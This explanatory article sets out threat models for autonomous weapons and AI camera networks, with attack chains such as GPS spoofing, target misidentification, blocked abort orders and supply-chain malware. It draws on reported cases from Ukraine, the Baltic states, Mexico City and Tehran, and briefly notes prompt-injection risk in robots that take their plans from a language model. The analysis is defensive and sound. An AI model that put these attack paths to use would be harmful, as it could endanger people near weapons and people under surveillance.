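# Cyber-physical threat models for AI-controlled weapons and surveillance systems

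## What is a cyber-physical threat to a weapon or a surveillance system?

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and either controls physical action or directs people to take it. Examples include power grids, driverless cars and factory robots, as well as many modern weapons and police camera networks. A cyber-physical threat is anything that could turn a problem in such a system's software, data or sensors into physical damage or injury. *RobResilience* (2026), a paper on keeping robots working under attack, cites precedents including Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and the hacking of Ukraine's power grid, which caused a blackout. Neither case involved AI, but both showed that hackers can cause physical damage from a distance.

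Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. AI surveillance systems use AI software to search, match or flag the output of cameras or other sensors. Armies increasingly connect the two through command software, which combines information from sensors, maps, orders and weapons in one view for commanders.

### The loop from sensor to action

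All of these systems repeat the same cycle. Sensors measure the world, software interprets the measurements, software or a person decides what to do, and something acts on the decision. The action changes the world, which the sensors then measure again. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, describes this as a closed loop of perception, reasoning and action. For weapons and surveillance, it helps to split reasoning into interpreting and deciding, because often a machine interprets the measurements and a person decides what to do.

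The table places three systems on the loop. A loitering drone is an aircraft that carries a warhead and can wait over an area before it dives on a target.

| Stage | Loitering drone | Gun that shoots down drones | City camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera, satellite positioning, motion sensors | Radar and cameras | Street cameras, number-plate readers |
| Interpreting | Software works out where the drone is and what objects are in view | Software tracks each flying object and classifies it | Software matches faces or plates against a list, or flags an event |
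| Deciding | An operator picks the target, or software does | Software ranks the incoming objects; a crew approves or supervises | A dispatcher, officer or commander judges the alert |
| Acting | The drone dives and the warhead explodes | The turret turns and fires | Police go to the place, or a missile crew fires at it |

The last column differs from the others because a camera network has no moving part that can hurt anyone. Its actuator (the component that turns a signal into motion) is a person, such as an armed officer who drives to the address on the screen or a missile crew that enters the coordinates. That person may catch an error, but only with a source of information other than the screen.

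The loop matters for security because errors pass through it quickly. Feng and colleagues point out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure in perception or control before anyone corrects it. For example, an aircraft flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres for every second its software is wrong about what lies ahead. Feng and colleagues also note that a perception model that is harmless on its own can become hazardous once engineers connect it to actuators.

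Command software sits in the middle of many loops at once. Ukraine's Delta, for instance, takes in drone video, commercial satellite images, data from acoustic detectors and civilian reports sent through chatbots. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such software should count as a weapon in its own right once it can select targets and direct force without a human operator. This is a sensible way to look for threats, whatever its merits as a legal definition, because one false entry in a shared picture can reach many drones and crews without anyone tampering with them directly.

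### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and safety

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A system is compromised when an attacker gains the power to read, alter or block part of it, which correspond to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability respectively. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of machines partly controlled by remote computers, redefines all three properties in terms of what happens to the physical process.

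A loss of confidentiality can also lead to physical harm. Someone who watches street camera footage without permission can learn a commander's daily route and use it to target a missile. Attackers reportedly used street cameras in Tehran this way. The cameras keep working normally, so their owner may not notice the intrusion.

Integrity covers incoming measurements, the software and its updates, and outgoing commands. Suppose an attacker alters the tracking data sent to an anti-drone gun so that a friendly helicopter appears on the display as a hostile drone. The gun may then fire on the helicopter, and a crew that relies on the display may approve the shot.

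Availability is the main concern for people protected by an anti-drone gun, because an attacker who takes the gun offline for even ten minutes can send in drones during that time. Availability also includes the ability to stop an attack, because a blocked radio link can keep an abort order from reaching a drone already on its way. The review of cloud-assisted systems treats availability as the ability to keep operating acceptably when messages go missing or a jammer blocks the channel, with a local fallback ready. It adds accountability as a fourth property, meaning the ability to reconstruct afterwards which software version, update or human approval contributed to a physical outcome.

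Safety is a separate requirement, even though a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability can already injure someone, partly because a system can preserve all three and still cause serious harm. An order can be secret, genuine and on time and still send a warhead into the wrong building because the software misread an unaltered picture. Protective measures can also conflict with each other. A control panel that locks everyone out after several wrong passwords keeps an intruder from using the gun, but it may also keep the crew from switching it off.

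Engineers who work on such systems have mostly accepted the point. According to *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the framework for cyber-physical systems from NIST, the US standards agency, groups security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience under "trustworthiness". In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) go further and put safe physical behaviour first in their list of goals for a robot that takes its plans from a large language model. They note that a malicious instruction that would only make a chatbot write misleading text can contribute to a collision when the same kind of model steers a machine.

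A weapon exists to do damage, so safety needs a special meaning for it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American weapons of this type, provides one with the term "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. The directive explicitly rejects lowering the risk by building a weapon that never fires.

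### Attack, accident and misuse

Engineers have long divided the work between safety specialists, who deal with random faults and unlucky circumstances, and security specialists, who deal with people who intend harm. Feng and colleagues accept the distinction but show that it works poorly for machines that sense and move. For example, an attacker's laser pulse and an unfortunate reflection can produce the same misreading in lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the machine may hit the same obstacle either way. The Department of Defense's definition of "failure" similarly lists coding errors and human error alongside cyber-attacks, jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real).

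The cause of an incident still matters for preventing the next one. An attacker who finds that a weakness has been repaired looks for another, whereas fixing a loose cable doesn't prompt a new kind of failure. Past accident rates therefore help predict future accidents but are much less useful for predicting attacks. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that run physical equipment, classifies adversarial events separately from structural, environmental and accidental ones.

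Deliberate misuse by the owner, such as a government using its cameras to hunt dissidents or an army sending its drones against civilians, falls outside the subject of cyber-physical threats. The system is doing what its owner wants, so better passwords or sturdier sensors would only make it do so more reliably, and the remedies lie in law and politics. Besides outside hackers, the analysis should cover insiders who exceed the authority the owner gave them, such as a police employee who uses a valid login to look up a former partner's movements, or a technician who changes a weapon's settings without orders. These insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain.

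### What a threat model is

A threat model is a structured account of what could be lost, who could cause the loss, how they could do it, and whether the existing protections would stop them. A first sketch for the anti-drone gun might list the possible losses as the lives of the people it defends and of anyone else within its range. An enemy army or a bribed contractor could cause those losses, perhaps by tampering with the radar data or the maintenance computer. The протections might include login checks, a crew watching the gun, and perhaps a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the barracks.

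Engineers get the most from the exercise early. Nagaraja and colleagues describe it as an established way of finding risks in the design phase, before weaknesses become part of the finished product. (The methods for doing it systematically are a subject of their own.)

To judge a claim that a system is secure, a reader also needs to know what its threat model excludes. Nagaraja and colleagues study a single unarmed ground robot, and they exclude attackers with the resources of a state, tampering with the language model's training data, and robots that work in groups. These limits are reasonable for a research robot, but for a weapon they would leave out states, the most likely adversary, and, in the case of drones, the common tactic of fighting in groups.

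### How much the human does

The deciding stage can contain a great deal of human judgement or none. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, sets out the usual vocabulary:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. In the strictest arrangement the operator approves every shot.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages by itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
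- With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages after activation without anyone intervening.

The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A "fire and forget" missile can count as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. If the person chooses a group of targets, the Department of Defense requires the group to be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than all tanks of one model. The anti-drone gun is typically classed as a supervised weapon. The department exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend occupied bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A crew facing twenty incoming drones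 may not have time to approve each shot. These rules date from 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS.

The labels describe how an army uses a weapon, which may differ from what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". This should worry anyone drawing up a threat model, because if only a rule keeps the person in the loop, the machinery doesn't require a human decision, and a mistake or an intruder might remove that step.

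### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

At the far end of this scale are weapons completely beyond human control, which Bareis and Bächle's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* described as largely a conceptual possibility. That judgement quickly became outdated. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine injured that day. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48.

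In August The New York Times reported that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city held terrain images for navigation, and the experts said its code showed what kinds of target the system had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software picks the object to hit, for instance a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by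 an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places the explosion near the petrol station.

The evidence is limited, partly because it comes from officials and experts of a country at war with the drone's makers. The reporters saw and photographed two other wrecks with the same module, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. A missing antenna proves that nobody was steering by radio, but nobody steers a drone on a fixed course by radio either, so the claim about target selection rests mainly on the code. These also may not be the first such deaths anywhere. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports only that experts believe these are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

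Whether the weapon was "autonomous" is also debatable, because it depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software did something close to final guidance, which American policy would allow in a semi-autonomous weapon. If the target was the tank, the software chose it. The second reading seems better, since the choice of object was reportedly left to the machine and nobody could review it, but the weapon was less clearly autonomous than the headlines suggest.

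No one has reported that this drone was hacked. Its owner sent it to the station on purpose, and in that respect the deaths belong under deliberate use. For a threat model, the drone's design is the relevant part. Because it has no radio, an attacker has no link to jam or take over, and its own side can't call it back. Its makers also left the minicomputer unencrypted, so the Ukrainian experts could read its images and code. Anyone else who recovered an intact one could also have learned what the drone looks for.

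## How can a compromised autonomous weapon cause physical harm?

A compromised autonomous weapon causes physical harm only when other conditions are also met, such as people standing where its warhead lands. An intruder who copies a drone's maps or crashes its software in the hangar has compromised it without injuring anyone. Security engineers call the sequence of steps from first access to physical harm an attack chain. In the five kinds that matter for autonomous weapons, the weapon goes to the wrong place, picks the wrong target, fails to defend, fails to stop, or sets off a fight between others.

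### The wrong place

An attacker can redirect a weapon without altering its warhead or targeting software, either by taking over its commands or by feeding its navigation false position signals. The weapon hurts people only if it arrives armed at a place with people in it. That is far from certain, since a diverted drone may run out of fuel over a forest instead.

This path has the best evidence. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, describes transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, that broadcast counterfeit satellite signals strong enough to pull Ukrainian long-range drones off course. One drone hit an oil depot in Latvia on May 7, 2026 and exploded. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia, and the next day a drone alert closed Vilnius airport and sent Lithuania's parliament into shelters. Livingstone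 reports no injuries from the diverted drones. The drone that wounded two civilians in Romania later that month was launched by Russia itself.

Autonomy could make a diversion more dangerous. A drone with fixed coordinates and a false position will probably hit whatever lies at the wrong spot, often a field, whereas a drone that searches for targets on arrival may find some there. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about ten Ukrainian quadcopters that flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Under such an instruction, bystanders are protected only if the drones are in the right place.

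### The wrong target

An attacker could also make the weapon mistake an ambulance or a friendly vehicle for a target. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), mentions deceiving sensors, sabotaging training data and corrupting data streams as ways to do this.

For the error to cause harm, the misread object must come within the weapon's reach and every later check must miss the mistake. On a supervised gun, the later check is a crew with some source of information besides the display, while a drone without a radio has no later check. Friendly-fire accidents show that crews sometimes shoot on a wrong identification, so it is realistic that a crew would miss the error and fire, although nobody has publicly shown an attacker causing this.

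### A defence that stays silent

Disabling a defensive weapon hurts people only if a real attack arrives while it is down and nothing else stops that attack. The intruder therefore has to know when the attack is coming. An army that can coordinate the intrusion with the attack is much better placed to do this than a lone hacker. Vignard points out that malicious code can sit in a system unnoticed until someone triggers it, so an intruder could plant the code in advance and trigger it when the attack begins.

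An attacker may be able to keep a defensive weapon from firing without disabling it, by getting an incoming drone labelled as friendly. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. A day later, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that the defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base. This account was preliminary and involved no hacking. If it is right, one misidentification was enough to keep the defence from firing, and an attacker who could cause the same mistake would get the same result.

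### An order that does not arrive

Blocking an abort order takes less skill than forging an attack order, because jamming does not require a password. But blocking an abort order causes harm only under certain conditions, which the attacker may not control. The owner must have a reason to stop the weapon after launch, such as a bus pulling up beside the target. There must also be enough time before impact for the abort order to work, and the weapon must not be designed to abort automatically when it loses contact. On most flights nobody wants to abort, so blocking the abort channel has no effect.

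### Retaliation

A compromised weapon can also kill indirectly, by making one side believe that another has attacked it. This requires the victims to blame the wrong party, or mistake an accident for a deliberate strike, and retaliate before they discover the error.

Vignard warns of a "flash conflict", in which competing military systems might escalate by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. This might happen by accident, or an attacker might cause it on purpose. Vignard compares this to sudden stock market crashes in which trading programs react to each other too quickly for people to step in. Programs can produce absurd results together even when each follows its own rules correctly. For example, two automatic pricing programs once raised the price of a biology textbook worth less than $40 to more than $23 million.

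The Baltic incidents are a partial test of this risk, and so far governments have shown restraint. NATO condemned the strikes and scrambled jets, but according to Livingstone it threatened no retaliation, and no member invoked the clause that treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Those governments had hours or days to think, and they knew whose drones had landed on their territory. A flash conflict requires automated responses on both sides, so their restraint is little evidence for or against that scenario. A slower escalation, in which a stray weapon is used as a pretext, looks more plausible. Newswav's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory. Lithuania's foreign minister accused Moscow of running smear campaigns.

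### What UNIDIR warned of in 2017

Most of these paths exist for any weapon that runs on software. Vignard also identified weaknesses that are unique to autonomous weapons, or at least worse in them. Three of these weaknesses can now be checked against weapons in use.

Operators can't check on a weapon that is out of contact, and Vignard asks how they would know that nobody had compromised it. In 2017 this was mostly a question about the future, but it now applies to weapons in use, such as the Molniya drones without antennas that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike. However, these drones fly for a short time and receive no commands on the way, so an attacker has to tamper with them before launch or deceive their sensors in flight. The owner can still inspect the software before launch, so the main open question is whether anyone does so in a war that uses up drones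 by the thousand.

Vignard's second concern is long deployments, which give an adversary time to find and exploit a flaw. The report cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, and an estimate that such flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average. If the owner discovers a flaw while a weapon is on a long mission, no one may be able to patch it, recall it or even shut it down.

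This fits a sea mine or an unattended sentry gun better than an attack drone that is gone within hours. For drones, the relevant period seems to be the life of the design. An enemy who recovers one intact can study it for months while the factory keeps making copies, as the unencrypted computers in the Molniya wrecks suggest. Vignard notes that a flaw in shared code is present in every weapon that runs it, so an attacker who learns how to deceive one drone may be able to deceive the whole production run.

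The last concern is that operators who get used to inventive machines lose one way of noticing sabotage, because odd behaviour no longer alarms them. Vignard recalls an inventive move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts called the move non-human because no person would have thought of it.

The drones in the Ukrainian record don't seem to behave inventively. They recognise objects and navigate, and when they do something odd, the most likely cause is an error or interference. Tampering would still be hard to detect, because drones go astray so often that one more case is weak evidence of it. In the Baltic case, Lithuania's foreign minister calls the diversions deliberate, whereas Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by Newswav, allows that they may be an accidental effect of Russian electronic warfare. If governments and analysts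 can't agree on whether deviations of dozens of kilometres were intentional, a drone crew is unlikely to recognise a subtle change in one weapon's target list.

### The link that steers and the link that recalls

The Zaporizhzhia drone, with no radio to hijack and no way to be recalled, is at one end of a range of designs.

| Design | What an attacker can do through the command link | What the owner can do after launch |
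|---|---|---|
| Two-way link | Jam it, watch unprotected video, send false commands if the protection fails | See, steer and stop |
| Receiver that accepts only a stop order | Jam the order, or forge one if the codes leak | Stop, but not see |
| No link | Nothing | Nothing |

The safety value of a link depends on how often a recall order would get through. In a thousand launches, let *h* be the number in which an attacker would use the link to hurt someone, *r* the number in which the owner would want to recall the weapon to spare someone, and *q* the share of those recall orders that would arrive. If the harm in each case is about equal, removing the link makes people safer only when *h* is larger than *r* × *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 2 and *r* is 20. If jamming lets through one order in twenty, the recall prevents harm in one launch per thousand, and removing the link makes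 people slightly safer. If half the orders arrive, the recall prevents harm in ten, and removing the link makes people less safe.

Nobody has published real values for these quantities, but comparing them explains why the choice looks different at the front than over a city well behind it. At the front, jamming is so heavy that a recall signal would rarely arrive.

Armies, however, remove a drone's radio mainly to help it reach its target despite jamming, not to protect bystanders. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes a Russian drone that finds and attacks targets without a communication link and has struck groups of people, including at markets. The army that launches such a drone can't recall it, which puts the people below at greater risk.

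The same entry calls the V2U immune to electronic countermeasures, but that is not true of every drone without a command link. The Baltic diversions worked through satellite navigation, and a drone without a command link can still carry a satellite receiver. Stored terrain images, like those in the Zaporizhzhia drone, reduce the dependence on satellites, but an attacker can then try to deceive the camera instead. Removing the link also doesn't prevent tampering in the factory or during an update, and it makes such tampering more dangerous because nobody can notice the problem or recall the drone once it is in the air.

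A recall protects bystanders only from strikes that the weapon's owner wants to stop. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia case was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and exploded short of them. An operator with a video link might have seen people nearby, but whoever sent the drone had chosen a petrol station in a city, so there is little reason to think that person would have recalled it.

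Some designs offer a compromise. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video that radio jamming can't block, though the cable limits the range. The stop-only receiver in the table is another. A forged stop order wastes an attack drone but endangers no bystander at the target. On an anti-drone gun, a forged stop order could get the people it protects killed, so the sensible design depends on what the weapon is for.

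### The public record

Known compromises of military drones go back decades, and the early ones mostly involved spying. In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used a 26-dollar program to capture live video from American Predator drones. The militants could intercept the video because it was unencrypted. American officials confirmed the interception but said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft. The video may have helped the militants know when to leave.

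Stolen video may already have contributed to deaths. In 2010 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said his organisation had used intercepted footage from an Israeli drone to prepare its 1997 ambush of Israeli commandos at Ansariya in Lebanon, in which twelve Israelis died. That is one side's account, given thirteen years later. The attackers used their own bombs, without interfering with any Israeli weapon.

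In October 2011, Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew armed drones over other countries, and that it kept coming back after technicians removed it. Wired's sources said the malware recorded keystrokes in the cockpits. The Air Force confirmed the infection but said it was a common password stealer on a support network separate from the flight controls, and that pilots never lost the ability to fly safely. No outside investigator has published findings that settle the matter.

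Two months later Iran displayed an almost undamaged RQ-170, an unarmed American stealth reconnaissance drone. The United States admitted losing the aircraft and asked for it back. How Iran got it remains in dispute. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction. The engineer's account is technically conceivable and fits the drone's good condition, but military satellite signals are encrypted and therefore hard to counterfeit, and Iran had an incentive to credit its own skill.

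In 2016 The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden showing that British and American intelligence services had watched the video feeds of Israeli drones from a listening post in Cyprus, in an operation dating back to 1998. SOFX's *Ukrainian Drone Crashes in Estonia, Russian GPS Jamming Blamed* (2025) describes a Baltic case from August 2025, in which a Ukrainian combat drone crashed in southern Estonia. Estonian authorities thought Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted it. By May 2026, Livingstone writes, Lithuania was counting 36 spoofing transmitters in the region, up from three at the start of 2025.

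Attackers have meanwhile turned to the software supply chain. An early breach hit the distributors of "1001", a Russian modification of commercial drone software. The most serious public case came later, in late October 2026, when Quantum Systems, a Munich company that supplies reconnaissance drones to the German military, the Bundeswehr, discovered intruders in its network. Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* relays a Der Spiegel report, based on unnamed security sources, that the attackers had planted malware in an update for QBase, the program crews use to plan missions. The company confirmed an active attack by hostile actors. *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), from the Russian trade site SecurityLab, adds that the false update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, and that its irregular distribution raised suspicion.

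The Bundeswehr stopped flying the company's drones but had resumed by November 13. No one has confirmed that the malware reached a drone's onboard systems, and the number of customers who installed it is not publicly known. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026) reports that three German security agencies were investigating and that the attackers and their motives were still unknown. The company maintains that operators face no risk.

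The case supports two earlier warnings. Zeniewski notes in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* that military drones are generally better protected than consumer models but remain exposed through firmware updates, ground stations and suppliers. Vignard predicted that armies might ground a whole class of weapons while they determined whether an incident was a malfunction, a human mistake or an attack. Vignard imagined this following a massacre or a friendly-fire strike, but in Germany a suspicious file led to the grounding. Nobody was hurt, but if the army had been fighting, its units would have lost their aerial view while the drones were grounded.

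### No confirmed takeover of target selection

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hurting people by taking over a weapon's choice of target. The Baltic diversions come closest, since they turned armed drones away from their owners' targets and one drone exploded on allied soil, but the interference changed only the drones' route, not their choice of target. In the deaths attributed to autonomous drones in Ukraine, the weapons were apparently working for the side that launched them.

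This is reassuring only to the extent that such a case would become public. An army whose own weapon killed its soldiers has reasons to call it a malfunction, and the attacker may keep quiet in order to use the same access again. The explosion may also destroy the computer that held the evidence. The public learned of the interception of Israeli drone video eighteen years after it began, and only because someone leaked the documents.

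Secrecy also has limits. News of the malware infection at Creech Air Force Base reached the press within weeks, and Iran displayed its captured US drone within days. If a hijacked weapon killed two soldiers in a trench, their deaths might pass for ordinary losses, but an attack that killed fifty people in a barracks would leave survivors and families asking questions.

If someone starts out thinking it equally likely that an autonomous weapon has or hasn't been hijacked, the lack of public reports should lower their estimate by an amount that depends on how likely a hijacking was to become public. If that chance is 80 per cent, the estimate should fall from 50 per cent to about 17. If it is only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 44. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a spectacular hijacking but poor evidence against a small one, which is less likely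 to become public. Weapons that select their own targets have also been in use for only a few years, so attackers have had little to take over until recently.

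## How can a compromised surveillance system get people hurt?

American, Israeli and Russian officials have all described killings that were prepared with the help of hacked cameras. By contrast, nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker hurt people by taking over an autonomous weapon's choice of target.

A compromised camera system causes harm through people who act on what it shows them or fail to act because it shows them nothing. An intruder can copy footage to find out where someone is, or send armed police after the wrong person by altering a match or the list of wanted people used to make it. Blinding the cameras can leave guards unaware of an attack until it arrives. The best-documented cases involve copied footage.

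### The cartel's hacker in Mexico City

In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the leader of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, made this public in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025).

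The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out some who might interest the cartel. One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché at the embassy. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and location data, then used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

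This account comes from three sources. The cartel contact described the hacker and the phone data, the FBI described the use of the cameras, and the case agent described the killings. The auditors were examining how the FBI protects its staff and operations, not investigating murders. They don't say how many victims there were or how the hacker got into the camera system. Still, the case agent directly connects the stolen information to deaths, and most camera cases lack evidence that direct.

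It is hard to tell how much the cameras contributed to those deaths and how much the phone did. Location data can show that the attaché spent an hour on a certain street, but only an image can show who else was there. The hacker probably got the most from using both, since the phone's location would have shown which camera to open. This may also be why the hacker could manage without AI, which the auditors' account doesn't mention.

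### Tehran's traffic cameras

On February 28, 2026, the first day of a US-Israeli war on Iran, an Israeli air strike killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of the preparations. According to its sources, Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the encrypted images to servers in Israel.

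One camera was particularly useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Software added details to a file on each guard, such as their home address, hours of duty, route to work and which official they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a record of habits a "pattern of life".

Israel had also been monitoring Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. Shortly before the attack, it learned that a meeting planned for the evening of February 28 had moved to the morning, and planners rescheduled the strike. Intelligence from sources such as the cameras and phone networks then showed senior officials on their way to the compound. The strikes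 began shortly after nine in the morning. They reportedly also killed the wife and daughter of Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba.

There is good evidence that Israel had access to the cameras. Hackers had repeatedly broken into Iranian camera systems since 2021, and one group claimed in 2022 to have entered more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. In September 2025, five months before the strike, the deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee complained publicly that Israel controlled "all the cameras at our intersections", a claim an Iranian politician had little reason to invent.

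The claim that the cameras helped to kill Khamenei rests on anonymous sources. Kang and Mednick (2026) reported it for the Associated Press in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*. The full text, which SecurityWeek republished under the same title, cites an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a second person briefed on it. The details match the Financial Times's account so closely that the two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. Israeli officials might have reasons to play up the hacking, since doing so would frighten the surviving leaders and draw attention away from human spies.

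Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, survived the attack. In an interview with an Iranian journalist, reported in The Irish Times' *‘Everything was wrecked’* (July 2026), he confirmed that Israel had known about the meetings and spoke of a "security gap that probably still exists". The report doesn't mention cameras.

Even if the sources are right, Israel might not have needed the cameras. The Financial Times describes them as one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, and its sources considered an American human source "more concrete". The cameras may have mattered most for making sure the target was there, which Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm independently. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, told the Associated Press that seeing a face on a screen helps in deciding to strike.

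The Associated Press also describes an earlier case, from the twelve-day war of June 2025. According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras to find and bomb a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. Iran seems to have blamed phones at least in part for exposing its leaders, because it cracked down on security guards' use of them that year.

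### When only the timing connects a hack to a strike

Amazon's security researchers have proposed the term "cyber-enabled kinetic targeting" for hacking done to guide a physical attack. *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, a post from Amazon's cloud computing business, distinguishes this from hacking that itself causes physical damage, as Stuxnet did. The post describes hacking campaigns by two Iranian groups. Imperial Kitten, which the researchers suspect of working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, targeted ships, and MuddyWater, which the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, targeted cameras in Jerusalem.

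| Stage | The ship | Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | December 4, 2021: the group breaks into a vessel's AIS platform, which handles ships' identities and positions | May 13, 2025: the group sets up a server |
| Cameras | August 14, 2022: the group expands its campaign, and in one incident gets into the cameras aboard a vessel | June 17, 2025: the group reaches live street footage on another hacked server |
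| Search for a target | January 27, 2024: the group looks up the location of one specific ship | None reported |
| Attack | February 1, 2024: Houthi forces in Yemen fire missiles at that ship, without effect | June 23, 2025: Iran fires missiles at Jerusalem |

AWS calls the correlation in the shipping case "unmistakable". AWS doesn't name the ship, but it was probably the container ship *Koi*, since CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported two missiles fired "likely towards the M/V Koi" that day. Both fell into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Attacks Continue Unabated Despite Multiple U.S. Strikes*, the Houthis had claimed a hit on the *Koi* a day earlier, but the shipping company CMA CGM denied that the ship was hit.

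The search for that exact ship five days before the missile attack suggests a link, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many other ships the hackers looked up, and AWS gives no figure. If they searched for hundreds, one of them was fairly likely to come under fire eventually. Merchant ships also broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so the Houthis could have found the *Koi* without a hacker. Nobody has shown that Imperial Kitten passed anything to them. The cameras add little to this case, because the group got into them almost a year and a half before the search, and AWS doesn't claim that they were on the *Koi*.

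The dates don't prove AWS's claim that the timing in Jerusalem "is not coincidental". The war had begun by June 13 and lasted twelve days, with Iran firing missiles at Israel, so almost any day the hackers opened the streams would have been close to a strike. AWS also dates an Israeli warning about hacked cameras to June 23, the day of the missile attack, but Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) reported such a warning on June 20.

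The warning suggests a somewhat different use of the cameras. In The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*, former cybersecurity official Refael Franco says the Iranians were trying to see where their missiles had hit so they could improve their precision. Footage used this way can make the next salvo deadlier, even though it doesn't help choose the first target. AWS doesn't identify any building that Iran hit or person it hurt because of the Jerusalem streams.

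ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports another case from the same war. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said that Iran hijacked a street camera by the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute. This is stronger evidence of coordination than matching dates because it links a particular camera to a particular building. However, the institute's address is public, so Iran didn't need the camera to find it and most likely used it to watch the impact.

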